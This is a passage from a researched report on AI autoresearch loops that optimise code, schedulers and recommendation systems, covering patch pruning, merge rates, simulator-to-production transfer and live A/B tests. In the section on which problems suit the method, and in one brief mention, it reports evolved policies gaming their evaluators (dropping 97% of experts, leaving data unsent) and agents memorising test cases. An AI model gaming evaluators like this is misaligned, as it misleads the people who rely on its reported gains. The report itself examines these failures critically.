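    find the change whose removal costs least
    stop if removing it costs more than the minimum worthwhile gain
    remove it from current
compare current with the final version on new runs
```

The last comparison matters because several small losses can add up. Corrections should also stay with the changes they correct. For example, the agent's correction of its own error in llama.cpp would seem useless in an ablation that measured only speed.

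### How well automatic pruning works

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (November 2026) did something similar for correctness rather than speed in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, reverted each block of changed lines separately and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary, meaning the tests still passed without them. That was slightly less than in developers' own patches. Under a stricter check that also looked at behavior the tests missed, the agents' share was slightly higher than the developers'.

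They then tried two ways to clean up patches without the benchmark's hidden tests:

| Method | Unneeded blocks it found | Removed blocks that were truly unneeded | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert each block and run the visible tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| Ask the model to justify each block | 36% | 66% | 98% |

The first method could be used on only 2,495 patches, because the others lacked a usable test command or failed an initial check, so the two rows cover different patches. Even so, a team that pruned automatically with ordinary tests would break about one working patch in nine. Most of the wrongly removed blocks handled cases that no visible test covered. Asking the model to justify its changes is a safer first pass, and a person can then review the blocks that seem unnecessary for passing the tests.

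### Splitting the branch and weighing complexity

Open Skill Index's *Pi-autoresearch autoresearch-finalize* reproduces the pi-autoresearch project's instructions for splitting a finished run into branches. The agent takes only the kept experiments, groups them by idea and waits for a person to approve the groups. A script then creates a separate branch for each group, starting from the point where the run left the main branch, and checks that the branches together reproduce the final version. Because of this check, any pruning should happen before the split.

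No two groups may change the same file, so reviewers can merge the branches in any order. This works well for a build with many configuration files. But a loop that edits a single file, like Karpathy's, would end up with one large branch, which a person would have to split into patches that build on one another.

Each new branch also needs its own measurement. In the instructions' example, one group of changes cuts a test run from 42.3 seconds to 38.1, and the next cuts it from 38.1 to 31.7. The second pair of times includes the effect of the first group, but the second branch starts without that group. In the invented example, a branch containing only C would show no gain, so A and C belong in the same pull request.

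Whether a speedup justifies the added code depends on how often the code runs and how often people will have to change it. Suppose B's parser adds 300 lines and the page receives a million requests a day. Saving 20 ms on each request frees about 5.6 hours of processor time a day, worth 28 cents at five cents an hour. Unless users notice the 20 ms, one day of an engineer's work on the parser would cost more than it saves in years.

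Maintainers seem to prefer optimizations that replace code over ones that add it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15% in a typical rejected one. The difference also appeared among fixes by the same agent and within the same repositories, but deleting more code wouldn't necessarily get a particular fix merged.

### What happened to 2,260 performance pull requests

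In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. They drew both groups from the same set of popular GitHub repositories and matched them by week, from December 2024 to June 2026.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge, if merged | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
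| Median lines changed | 130.5 | 81 |
| Gave some evidence for the improvement | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Benchmark as main evidence, among those giving evidence | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning from the code as main evidence, among those giving evidence | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| At least one performance figure, among those giving evidence | 50.9% | 52.4% |

About half of the requests that included evidence gave no number. Peng and colleagues searched only the text, so they would have missed numbers in screenshots or linked dashboards. Few requests mentioned drawbacks. Of 96 caching or buffering changes that reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported using more memory, although caches nearly always use more.

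Among agents' requests that gave evidence, the share that relied mainly on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later. For people's requests, the share rose from 49.4% to 58.7%. Agents now report benchmarks about as often as people do, but Peng and colleagues did not rerun any of them, so the measurements may be no better than before.

Most of these requests almost certainly did not come from autoresearch loops. Most of the study period was before Karpathy released his repository in March 2026, and many of the requests didn't report the kind of number a loop needs to improve. The 54.4% figure is therefore a poor predictor of a loop's output. A loop does produce measurements, but it can also produce many small, entangled changes that fit one benchmark.

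### What a merge rate says about quality

A merge shows that someone with permission accepted the change, but it is weak evidence that the change works. Of the 30 merged fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran, 18 delivered a clear gain and matched any figure claimed for them, three fell short of their claims, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to build and run, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes, of which six held up, four partly held up and 13 did not. The merged and rejected fixes went through different tests, so comparing them can't show that maintainers recognize good fixes.

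Whether a change is merged also depends heavily on who submits it and to which repository. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests of all kinds and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to the outcome, for both people and agents. For agents' performance fixes, *Merged, Not Measured* reports a merge rate of 33% in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Adding tests or measurements to a fix made no detectable difference to whether it was merged.

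Part of the gap in merge rates between agents and people comes from people merging their own work. In five repositories that the researchers examined closely, maintainers and authors together merged 41% of agents' requests and 80% of people's. But many human authors merged their own requests without anyone else's approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. Peng and colleagues did not count self-merged requests separately, so their 19-point gap may have a similar cause.

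In the crewAI project, an agent proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt, and its request closed after eight days without approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

A team running loops can still learn from the share of changes that pass its own review, provided reviewers apply the same checks each time. A falling share suggests the loop's evaluator or guards are letting through more bad changes.

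### Model patches and developers' patches in 2025

An older comparison shows how much the loop adds. *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements* (Yi, Gay and Leitner, 2025) tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 65 tasks from four Java projects whose developers had already made the code faster. The models could retry when a patch failed to compile or pass the tests, but they received no benchmark results to show whether it had made the code faster.

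About 38% of the patches failed to apply, compile or pass the tests. Of the working patches that could be timed, 64% made the code more than 5% faster, and 34% made it more than 1.5 times as fast. Developers' patches achieved the larger speedup on 63% of the tasks. Hints helped the models a great deal. Without any, about a fifth of their working patches made the code more than 1.5 times as fast, while Gemini's rate was 46% when the prompt described the problem and included the benchmark's code.

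The comparison favored the developers, because Yi and colleagues chose tasks on which developers had succeeded and scored each one on the benchmark where the developer's patch did best. The models still sometimes beat the developers. On one Kafka task, the developer split a lock to reduce waiting, which made the code 1.28 times as fast. Gemini avoided taking the lock in some cases, which made the code 8.81 times as fast.

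These results come from single attempts by models from spring 2025. Agents now run benchmarks and use the results to revise their patches, and the best models score far higher on GSO than those of spring 2025. The study is still good evidence that models that can't measure their work need a person to tell them where to look.

### What each surviving change costs

The cost of a run should include people's time, and the team should divide it by the number of changes that it merges rather than the number that the loop keeps:

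cost per surviving change = (model fees + computing + hours of setup and review × hourly cost) / changes merged

WPP Research, part of the advertising group WPP, published detailed costs for a run of Karpathy's loop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. The agent ran 70 experiments in 18.5 hours, for $61.69 in model fees. The model was working for only 2.3 of those hours. At list prices, the 275,200 tokens it wrote cost about $4, and nearly all the remaining fees were for storing and rereading its context. Shortening the log would therefore save more money than shortening the edits.

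The post reports an 11.26% improvement in time to GPT-2 but does not explain how the figure was obtained. The loop can't have measured it in every experiment, because 70 experiments in 18.5 hours leaves about 16 minutes for each, which is too short to train a model to GPT-2's level. The post also omits the computing cost, the number of changes kept and the time spent on review, so the rest of this calculation uses invented figures.

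Suppose the run used $56 of GPU time, at $3 an hour for one GPU, and an engineer spent six hours on setup and review at $100 an hour and merged four changes. With model fees, the total is about $717, or $179 per merged change. Halving the model fees would save about $8 per change, while saving one hour of the engineer's time would save $25. On a machine with eight such GPUs, computing would cost $445, making it a major expense alongside the $600 for the engineer's time.

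The total should also include the cost of runs that produce nothing. If the team had made three similar runs that failed without taking any of the engineer's time, the cost would rise to about $267 per surviving change.

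## Carrying gains from a simulator into a running system

A team can time a faster parser on one machine before merging it, but testing a bad rule for spreading jobs over thousands of live machines could disrupt real work. Autoresearch loops therefore usually score schedulers, load balancers and cloud cost policies in a simulator, a program that imitates the machines and their workload. This makes it practical to run hundreds of experiments, but the policy that scores best in the simulator may do worse on real machines.

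### What a simulator saves and what it leaves out

Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulate Before You Scale* that testing one setup of a system that serves language models with 10,000 requests occupies a group of GPUs for about 18 minutes. BLIS, the simulator they built at IBM Research, runs the same test on an ordinary processor in about five seconds, roughly 200 times faster. It jumps from one event to the next, such as the arrival of a request or the end of a processing step, without waiting through the time in between. It also gives the same result whenever it runs the same policy on the same input, which removes noise from the score.

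A recorded workload, however, doesn't change in response to the policy. If a new policy slows some requests down, real users give up or try again, but the recording contains the same requests either way. It also leaves out future traffic and any failure that didn't happen during the recording.

Interactions between components are also easy to miss. Suppose a load balancer sends each request to the least busy of ten servers, which report their load once a second. If 100 requests arrive between two reports, all 100 go to the same server. In a simulator where the load balancer always has the current load, each server would get ten. Guhathakurta and colleagues describe this problem in real serving systems, where the overloaded server keeps receiving requests until its next report.

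Running a policy and carrying out its decisions also take time. *Autopoiesis* (2026) counts both times for a policy that rearranges a group of GPUs as demand changes. The evolved policy spent 10.9 seconds computing new plans and 110.9 seconds reconfiguring the GPUs, compared with 46.1 and 141.4 seconds for one of the hand-tuned policies. A simulator that counted only the time spent serving requests would have missed this difference.

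### Berkeley's ten problems

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) named this use of loops "AI-driven research for systems". The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, had language models rewrite a policy inside a simulator, scored each version on a set of workloads, and used the better versions as starting points for further rewrites. The team preferred simulators because simulators were fast and because real systems often had too much code for the models of 2025 to read at once. Agents now work in much larger codebases, so speed is the more lasting reason.

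*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) compared OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, three open-source frameworks for such searches. The researchers ran each framework on ten problems, three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro, for 100 iterations per run. Each problem therefore has six average scores, one for each pairing of framework and model, to compare with a human-designed solution.

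| Problem | Averages that beat the human solution |
|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 6 of 6 |
| Assigning language models to GPUs | 6 of 6 |
| Reordering tables before a language model reads them | 6 of 6 |
| Ordering database transactions known in advance | 6 of 6 |
| Renting spot machines across several regions | 6 of 6 |
| Controlling congestion in a data center network | 5 of 6 |
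| Renting spot machines in one region | 2 of 6 |
| Placing experts on GPUs | 1 of 6 |
| Sending data between clouds cheaply | 0 of 6 |
| Organizing a team of AI agents | 0 of 6 |

Of the 60 averages, 38 beat the human solution, four tied with it and 18 were worse. *Let the Barbarians In*, a SIGOPS blog post about the same work, reports that the models beat the best existing solutions in nearly all of the selected cases. That may be true of the best runs, but a team starting a single search should expect a lower success rate.

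Two of the perfect scores also come from weak comparisons. Nobody had published a policy for renting spot machines across several regions, so the team adapted one made for a single region. For database transactions, the human algorithm was designed for cases where the operations aren't all known in advance, while the evolved one could process the whole batch first. Under the original restrictions, the models only matched the human algorithm, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the models had seen it in their training data.

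### Renting spot machines without missing a deadline

Cloud companies rent out spare capacity as spot machines, which typically cost 60% to 90% less than regular "on-demand" machines, but the company can take them back at any time. Each move to another machine also adds setup time. The task is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible.

The best published human-designed policy, Uniform Progress, tries to keep the job on a steady schedule. If a job needs ten hours of computing and has 20 hours to finish, it should have done three hours of work after six hours. A job behind schedule has to run immediately, on a spot machine if there is one and otherwise on demand. The policy's weakness is that it accepts spot machines that soon disappear. If setup takes 12 minutes and the machine disappears after 15, the job gains only three minutes of work.

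The evaluator replays records of when spot machines were available, across various job lengths, setup delays, regions and processor types. A policy that misses any deadline is invalid. The search could use only 30% of the records, but the final score covers the full set, apparently including that 30%, so the test is not completely held out.

The October search used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, took five hours and cost less than $20. It started from a simple policy that uses spot machines until a deadline is at risk, because starting from Uniform Progress had given worse results. The best policy appeared at iteration 389 of 400. In simplified form, it works like this:

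```
spare = time until the deadline - computing time still needed
margin = a safety margin, larger when spot machines are unreliable

if spare is almost gone:
    use on-demand until spot machines are reliable again
else if spare is less than margin:
    use spot if available, otherwise on-demand
else if the job is on an on-demand machine:
    move to spot only if spot machines look stable
else if a spot machine is available and looks stable:
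    use it
else if spare is well above margin:
    wait
else:
    use on-demand until spare has recovered
```

The main improvement is that the policy can refuse a spot machine that looks likely to disappear. The policy saved 7% on average compared with Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% on a single record.

In December, GEPA with Gemini 3 Pro found another policy that cut the average cost by 6%. The "35% lower cloud costs" in the paper's introduction is the saving on the most favorable record. GEPA with GPT-5 also beat the human policy, by about 2.5%. The other two frameworks produced policies that cost 3% to 11% more than Uniform Progress on average, whichever model they used.

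These savings were all measured in the simulator, not on jobs running on rented machines. The records show when spot machines were available, but not how availability would change if a company moved hundreds of jobs to them at once. A real trial could begin with jobs that have loose deadlines, so that a mistake does little harm.

The deadline check can also sit outside the evolved code. *HELIOS* (2026) describes cloud cost policies that run inside a guardrail layer, which enforces the safety rules whatever the generated code does. Each decision takes microseconds because the language model writes the policy beforehand and isn't called when the policy runs.

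### Placing experts on GPUs

In a language model that uses only some of its experts for each piece of text, heavily used experts need several copies, spread so that no GPU is overloaded. The balance factor is the average load per GPU divided by the load on the busiest one, so 1 is perfect. All the main algorithms in the comparison scored 0.66, which means the busiest GPU does about one and a half times the average work.

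The evaluator is a 168-line simulator of a group of GPUs. Its workload imitates changes in demand using two public datasets, one of chat conversations and one of grade-school math problems. The score combines the balance factor with the placement algorithm's running time. *MoE Load Balancing*, from the Berkeley ADRS team, reports that the October search took about five hours and cost less than $10.

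The evolved algorithm sorts the experts by load and assigns them to the GPUs in order, reversing direction after each pass. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs. The first pass gives the GPUs loads of 8, 7, 6 and 5. The second runs backward and adds 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every GPU ends up with 9. Because a formula gives each expert's position, the program can place them all at once instead of looping through them.

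| Algorithm | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source version | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Unpublished version from a leading AI company | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Evolved version | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

The search rediscovered the back-and-forth pattern, which the company's version already used, and implemented it more efficiently. The December paper attributes the 13-fold speedup to ShinkaEvolve, but ShinkaEvolve's average scores on this problem were below the human score with both models. The 1.51 ms result therefore probably came from one good run.

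The algorithm's running time was measured, but the GPUs and their load were simulated. The benefit to a running service could be very small. The load balance did not improve, and if the service rebalanced its experts once a minute, saving 18 ms each time would free 0.03% of the minute. Moving experts between GPUs could also easily take longer than the 18 ms saved.

*TEMPO* (2026) shows how well a simulator can predict the effect of expert placement on real GPUs. For the DeepSeek-V3 model, the simulator picked the better of two policies in 14 of the 15 comparisons where the difference exceeded the noise. Its predictions of how much a policy would help were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, or 2.2 points after recalibration on the full system. That is accurate enough to choose between very different policies, but a predicted gain of 2% could easily be no gain. For Qwen3, calibration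 failed because results for identical placements varied by up to 11% from run to run.

### Which problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues recommend the approach for problems where the change is confined to one component, such as a scheduler or a cache. It should be easy to tell which of two solutions is better and whether both are correct. Each evaluation should also take little time and money, because a search may need thousands.

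They therefore expect poor results on protocols that many machines have to follow together, on database query rewrites, where it can be impossible to check that two versions always give the same answer, and on work that needs hours of GPU time per test. In October, a search for ways to compress a model's weights took 12 hours, and the resulting model predicted text 14.2% worse than one of similar size compressed with the existing method. They also advise using a conventional solver when a problem can be written as a standard optimization problem.

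The most serious objection is that a search finds whatever the simulator fails to rule out. In the expert-placement task, one version achieved excellent balance by giving no weight to 97% of the experts. This would have broken a real model immediately, but the simulator accepted it until the team required at least one copy of every expert. In the cloud data-transfer task, one version cut costs by 90% because it left some of the data unsent. Both mistakes were obvious once someone looked. An error in how the simulator models queues or delays would be harder to notice, because the resulting policy might look sensible.

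Policies can also fit the recorded workloads too closely, much as agents in other loops memorized test cases. Cheng and colleagues compared three amounts of feedback on the single-region spot task. Costs fell by 13.0% when the model was given the five scenarios where its policy did worst after each attempt, by 10.2% when it was given a detailed breakdown of every record, and by 7.7% when it was given only the total. They attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting.

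Another objection is that gains over a good hand-written policy are often small. *AgentServeSim* (2026) reports 50-iteration searches for better policies for serving AI agents. The best scheduling policy cut average completion time by 2.8%, and a policy for how long to keep data in memory cut it by 0.5%. Both gains are smaller than BLIS's median prediction error of 6.7%, but they can still be correct if the error affects the old and new policies equally. For example, if the simulator underestimates both completion times by 7%, the percentage gain doesn't change. An error that favors one policy would distort the gain, and only a test on real machines can rule that out.

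### Policies that reached real machines

Few of these projects have carried gains from a simulator into a running system. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey from November 2026, discusses five systems that use simulators or similar models to score scheduling and serving policies. Only some have reported tests on a real cluster, and only AlphaEvolve has reported use in production.

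AlphaEvolve's policy is part of Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of processor capacity while much of its memory is still free, and that memory is then stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that reduces this waste. For each machine that could run a job, it computes

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On one with 4 cores and 64 GB free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The rule picks the first machine, because using the second would leave just 2 cores to go with 56 GB of memory.

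Google evolved the rule in a simulator based on past snapshots of its data centers, tested it on newer snapshots not used in the search, and then released it to the whole fleet. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Releasing the rule was relatively safe because it only ranks machines that have already passed Borg's check that they can run the job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine where it doesn't fit.

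Google says that measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results, but it gives no simulated percentage to compare with the 0.7%. It also doesn't explain how it separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. The 0.7% is still the best evidence that a gain from such a loop can hold at full scale, because Google measured it in production and kept the rule.

The IBM project is a more detailed example of moving from a simulator to real hardware. llm-d, an open-source system for serving language models, normally accepts every request until its servers are saturated, then turns away low-priority ones. By then, long queues are already delaying important requests. Guhathakurta and colleagues used the BLIS simulator to evolve one policy that starts turning away low-priority requests earlier and another that slows them down in proportion to the load. They validated both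 on real H100 GPUs, and the llm-d project adopted both.

They report that the first policy cuts the 90th-percentile wait for the first word of an important response by up to 82% under overload. The second cuts the median time to complete a request by 32% to 48%. Some of this improvement comes at the expense of low-priority requests, so capacity does not increase by the same amount. The gains apply to overloaded systems, so a service that is rarely overloaded would see little change.

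The choice of simulator mattered a good deal when the team searched 420 ways of serving one model. BLIS recommended a four-GPU setup that met the target for response time. The other tools recommended either twice as many GPUs or setups that failed under load.

Some loops skip the simulator and test candidates on real hardware. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve at Google to improve how a compiled program's instructions are arranged in memory, and timed every candidate on real processors. The resulting policy made the Clang compiler 1.6% faster and also worked on two databases, but it did not speed up Google Search. After the team tuned the policy on Search's own workload, Search ran 0.23% faster than with the arrangement already in production. So even gains measured on real hardware may not carry over to a different program. Detecting such a small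 gain also takes unusually steady measurements. With 1% noise, the sample-size formula for benchmarks gives about 300 runs of each version, but the team reduced the variation between runs to 0.04% or less while training on Clang.

| Policy | Gain in simulation | Gain on real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's spot policies | 6% to 7% lower cost | Not tested |
| Berkeley's expert placement | 5 to 13 times faster to compute, same balance | Not tested in a serving system |
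| IBM's request policies | Used to select the policies | Up to 82% shorter waits and 32% to 48% faster completion, under overload |
| Google's Borg rule | Percentage not published | 0.7% of fleet capacity |
| Google's code arrangement | No simulator used | 1.6% on Clang, 0.23% on Search |

Other company reports are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that better rules for reorganizing stored data in Google's Spanner database cut write amplification, the amount of data physically written for each byte the database is given to store, by 20%. The post doesn't report how much this saved across the fleet. Meta (2026) describes AI agents that find and fix inefficient code as part of a program that has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. That total includes work by people, so the agents' share is unknown. The agents can cut an investigation from about ten hours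 to 30 minutes, but this saves engineers' time rather than power.

### A staged release

A team can move a policy from the simulator to the whole fleet in four stages, each of which can expose problems that the previous one can't. Before starting, the team should write down what result would stop the release and make sure it can switch back to the old policy quickly.

The team replays several weeks of recorded requests that the loop never used, under both the old and new policies. The replay software needs testing first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends cases with known answers, and the team can also check that replaying the old policy reproduces the actual delays. The recording must include busy periods, because nearly any policy works when there are enough machines. In an eleven-week replay described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a four-factor rule performed within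 0.1% of sorting jobs by priority. A result like that is a good reason to keep the simpler rule. If the new policy does better, the team can repeat the replay with servers failing and load reports arriving late.

In a shadow run, the new policy receives live data and logs its decisions while the old one stays in control. This shows how long the new policy takes to decide, whether it crashes on unfamiliar input and how often the two policies disagree. It can't show whether the new decisions are better, because they never take effect. The logs can also mislead when earlier decisions affect later ones. If the new policy would have put a job on machine A but the old one puts it on machine B, the new policy makes every later decision from a state it would not have created.

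**Running the change on a small share of the machines** is the first stage that measures real gains. For a scheduler, the team should assign whole clusters at random to the old or new policy. If both policies shared a cluster, one could look better just by pushing difficult jobs onto the other's machines. The trial should last at least a full week, since demand often differs between weekdays and weekends.

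Detecting a small gain takes many clusters. Suppose the expected gain is 0.7 percentage points of usable capacity and clusters normally differ by 2 points (one standard deviation). The formula gives 16 × 2² / 0.7², or about 130 clusters for each policy. If we instead measure how much each cluster changes from its own earlier level, and those changes have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, about eight clusters per policy are enough.

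The team can release the new policy in steps, for example from 1% of machines to 10%, then 50%, then all of them, checking for failures and slow requests at each step. Some problems appear only at larger scale, such as too many jobs competing for the same spot machines. Keeping a few randomly chosen clusters on the old policy lets the team keep measuring the gain as the workload changes. If the gain disappears, the team can recalibrate the simulator with the new measurements and run the loop again.

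## Testing offline gains on live users

When software chooses what people see, such as the order of a shop's search results or the next video in a feed, changes to it are meant to alter what people do. A loop can rarely wait for people to react, so it scores versions with an offline metric, and the best ones are tested on live users later. Many of those versions fail the live test. *AgentX* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, had AI agents develop new recommendation models. On public datasets, 104 of the agents' experiments beat a simplified version of the company's own model. Kuaishou tried 22 of these on live users. Five improved the live results, and two qualified for launch.

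### Why a better offline metric can fail live

Stored data records how people responded to the old system. Suppose a shop has always shown running shoes first and hiking boots on page three. Its logs contain many clicks on the shoes and almost none on the boots, because few people ever saw the boots. A new ranking that puts the boots first will get a low score because the logs contain so few clicks on them, even if customers would have preferred it. The offline metric is therefore biased toward rankings that resemble the old one. Hoberman's search experiment had the same flaw, since only articles from the existing top 50 could count as relevant.

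The metric is also a proxy for something harder to measure. YouTube wants viewers to be satisfied in the long run, but it trains its models on signals from single sessions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because the task is easier. An agent that can choose what the model predicts could therefore lower the error without improving anything for viewers. The YouTube team scores such changes by how well the model's predictions match long viewing, which is a fairer comparison but still a proxy for satisfaction.

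People also adapt to a change. Customers may click a redesigned button because it is new and ignore it a month later. If a feed starts to favor videos that people share, some creators will push viewers to share their videos, and sharing becomes a weaker sign of quality than it was in the old data. Data recorded before the change cannot include either reaction.

### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test measures how people respond directly, by showing each version to a randomly assigned group of real users over the same period. Each visitor sees the same version on later visits. Holidays and promotions affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

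Suppose 4% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a loop has produced a product page that might raise this to 4.2%, a relative gain of 5%. Each visitor either buys or doesn't, so the variance of a single result is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The sample-size formula for benchmarks then gives

*n* = 16 × 0.0384 / 0.002² ≈ 154,000 visitors for each version

If the shop has 20,000 visitors a day and splits them evenly, the test takes a little over 15 days. Suppose 4.00% of visitors buy on the old page and 4.18% on the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.0384 / 154,000), or about 0.07 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.04 to 0.32 points. The new page is very probably better, but the relative gain could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

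Detecting a relative gain of 1% would take 25 times as many visitors, or more than a year at this shop. A small business can therefore test only large changes individually. If its loop produces dozens of small changes, it has to test them together and won't know which ones helped.

Live tests, like benchmarks, sometimes make a change look better by chance. A loop that checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will keep several times as many of these false improvements as one that waits for the planned end, so the team should set the length of the test before it starts.

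### Two trials at Kuaishou

*AgentX*, published in June 2026, also reports a three-week trial in which agents worked on ranking rules instead of models. They could change the code and settings that order videos in Kuaishou's main feed and offers in its life-service section. Three copies of the system proposed 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live users and 10 qualified for full release.

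About 65% of the rejected ideas failed because they needed a setting that another experiment was already using. Several live tests can share the same users, but two tests can't give one setting different values for the same person. A loop that checks which settings are free before proposing ideas would avoid many of these rejections.

One of the agents' successful changes was a bonus for videos that people tend to share, save or replay. With the first version, watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to distinguish from noise, and the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The agents concluded that the bonus was also rewarding bait. The revised bonus applied only above a threshold and varied with how active the user was, and watch time rose by 0.071%. The revision also gave viewing time more weight in the underlying score, so the new bonus rule may not have caused the gain.

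The eight successful changes to the main feed together increased time in the app by 0.561%, or about 0.07% each. If this total is the sum of the separate test results, it is probably too high, because luck probably helped some of the winners from 100 live tests. Kuaishou could measure the total directly by withholding all eight changes from a random group of users for a month.

Each copy of the system produced about 1.1 launchable changes a week, compared with 0.08 for an engineer, but added only 3.7 times as much app time. These figures imply that an engineer's typical launch raised app time by about 0.21%, three times as much as an agent's. Engineers' ideas were also about twice as likely to reach launch. The agents added more app time overall because they tested many more ideas.

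A second Kuaishou system competed with experts on the same task in August 2026. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GLM-5.1 that designs strategies for recommending products alongside short videos and tunes their settings after each live test. People could block a strategy that endangered the system but could not edit it. The agent tested five strategies in turn, each on 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size. The main metric was the value of goods sold.

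| Strategy | Tuning time | Change in sales value | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' final version | 14 days | +2.7% | −0.2% to 5.6% |
| Agent's first | 1 day | +1.1% | −3.4% to 5.6% |
| Agent's second | 1 day | +2.6% | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Agent's third | 2 days | +2.9% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| Agent's fourth | 2 days | +3.3% | 1.4% to 5.1% |
| Agent's fifth | 2 days | +4.8% | 2.4% to 7.3% |

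Four of the agent's five strategies beat the existing system by more than the noise. The evidence that the agent beat the experts is much weaker. If the reported ranges are independent 95% intervals, the agent's final lead of 2.2 percentage points over the experts has an interval of roughly −1.6 to 5.9. The comparison covers only one tuning task, and tests of one or two days can't show whether customers' behavior changes once the novelty wears off.

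Other metrics make the result less clear. The agent's final strategy raised the number of orders by 1.1%, while the experts' raised it by 2.3%. Platform-wide sales rose by only 0.2% under the agent's strategy, with an interval from −0.4% to 0.8%. These results could reflect a real gain in one small part of the platform, or a strategy that mostly attracted purchases people would otherwise have made elsewhere in the app.

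### YouTube, Google Discover and Meta

At YouTube, Wang and colleagues divided the work between two agents, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. One proposes changes to a recommendation model's optimizer, architecture or training target, and scores them offline. The other decides each day which changes to try on live users and which live tests to stop. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

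The team reports live results for nine changes to two parts of the site. Eight significantly improved the main metric for the part they changed, seven by 0.09% to 0.21% and one by 1.10%. Six also improved a YouTube-wide metric, by 0.03% to 0.08%. Of the three that didn't improve the YouTube-wide metric, two were meant to speed up training and together made it eight times faster.

Only a very large service can measure such small gains. For the shop with a 4% conversion rate, detecting a relative gain of 0.06% would take more than a billion visitors for each version. YouTube uses different metrics, so this number doesn't apply directly there, but most companies couldn't run a loop that depends on gains this small.

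Wang and colleagues don't report how many live tests failed, so the nine results can't be used to calculate a success rate. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of all the engineers' launches on the same part of YouTube over six months, measured by the YouTube-wide metric. At Kuaishou, the agents' launches were smaller than the engineers'. The agents also took two weeks to find settings for the existing training target that improved both metrics, after engineers had tried for several months without success. The loop relied on live results alone because no offline metric could score the settings.

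Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, evaluates its loop's proposals mainly with live tests. In *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models choose the weights and thresholds that combine the scores of several ranking models. A second agent filters the proposals, a person reviews each test, and the results guide the next round. Two engagement metrics rose by 0.19% to 0.90% in the three stages of ranking where the team tried this. The gains were statistically significant, but the paper doesn't report intervals or the number of failed proposals. Testing this way removes the gap between offline and live results, but it suits tuning a handful of weights better than trying hundreds of code edits, because real users see the bad proposals too and every round takes as long as an A/B test.

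Meta has published a system of this kind without live results. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes agents that change the code and configuration of large recommendation models, which can take days to train. The paper measures how much human work the agents save. Over 31 experiments on one model, the average number of steps spent recovering from operational failures fell from 4.0 per experiment in an early phase to 0.5 in the last. An engineer's hands-on time fell from hours or days per idea to minutes. The agents can evidently run experiments, but it is unknown whether their changes help users.

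The Meta trial also shows that offline gains can disappear when the baseline model changes. Partway through, the team adopted a new baseline, and six changes in a row that had improved the old model failed on the new one. The agent attributed this to the new model already capturing the same signals. A team with a queue of candidates should therefore retest each one on the current production model before trying it on live traffic. Amazon's offline gains in book recommendation also remained to be confirmed, since its live pilots were still under way when it published.

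In each of these trials, the company that built the agents also measured the results.

| Trial | What the agents could change | Live tests | Successes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentX*, ranking rules | Code and settings | 100 | 10 launchable | 0.561% more app time from eight changes |
| *AgentX*, models | Model architecture | 22 | 5 positive, 2 launchable | 0.865% more live-stream viewing from two models |
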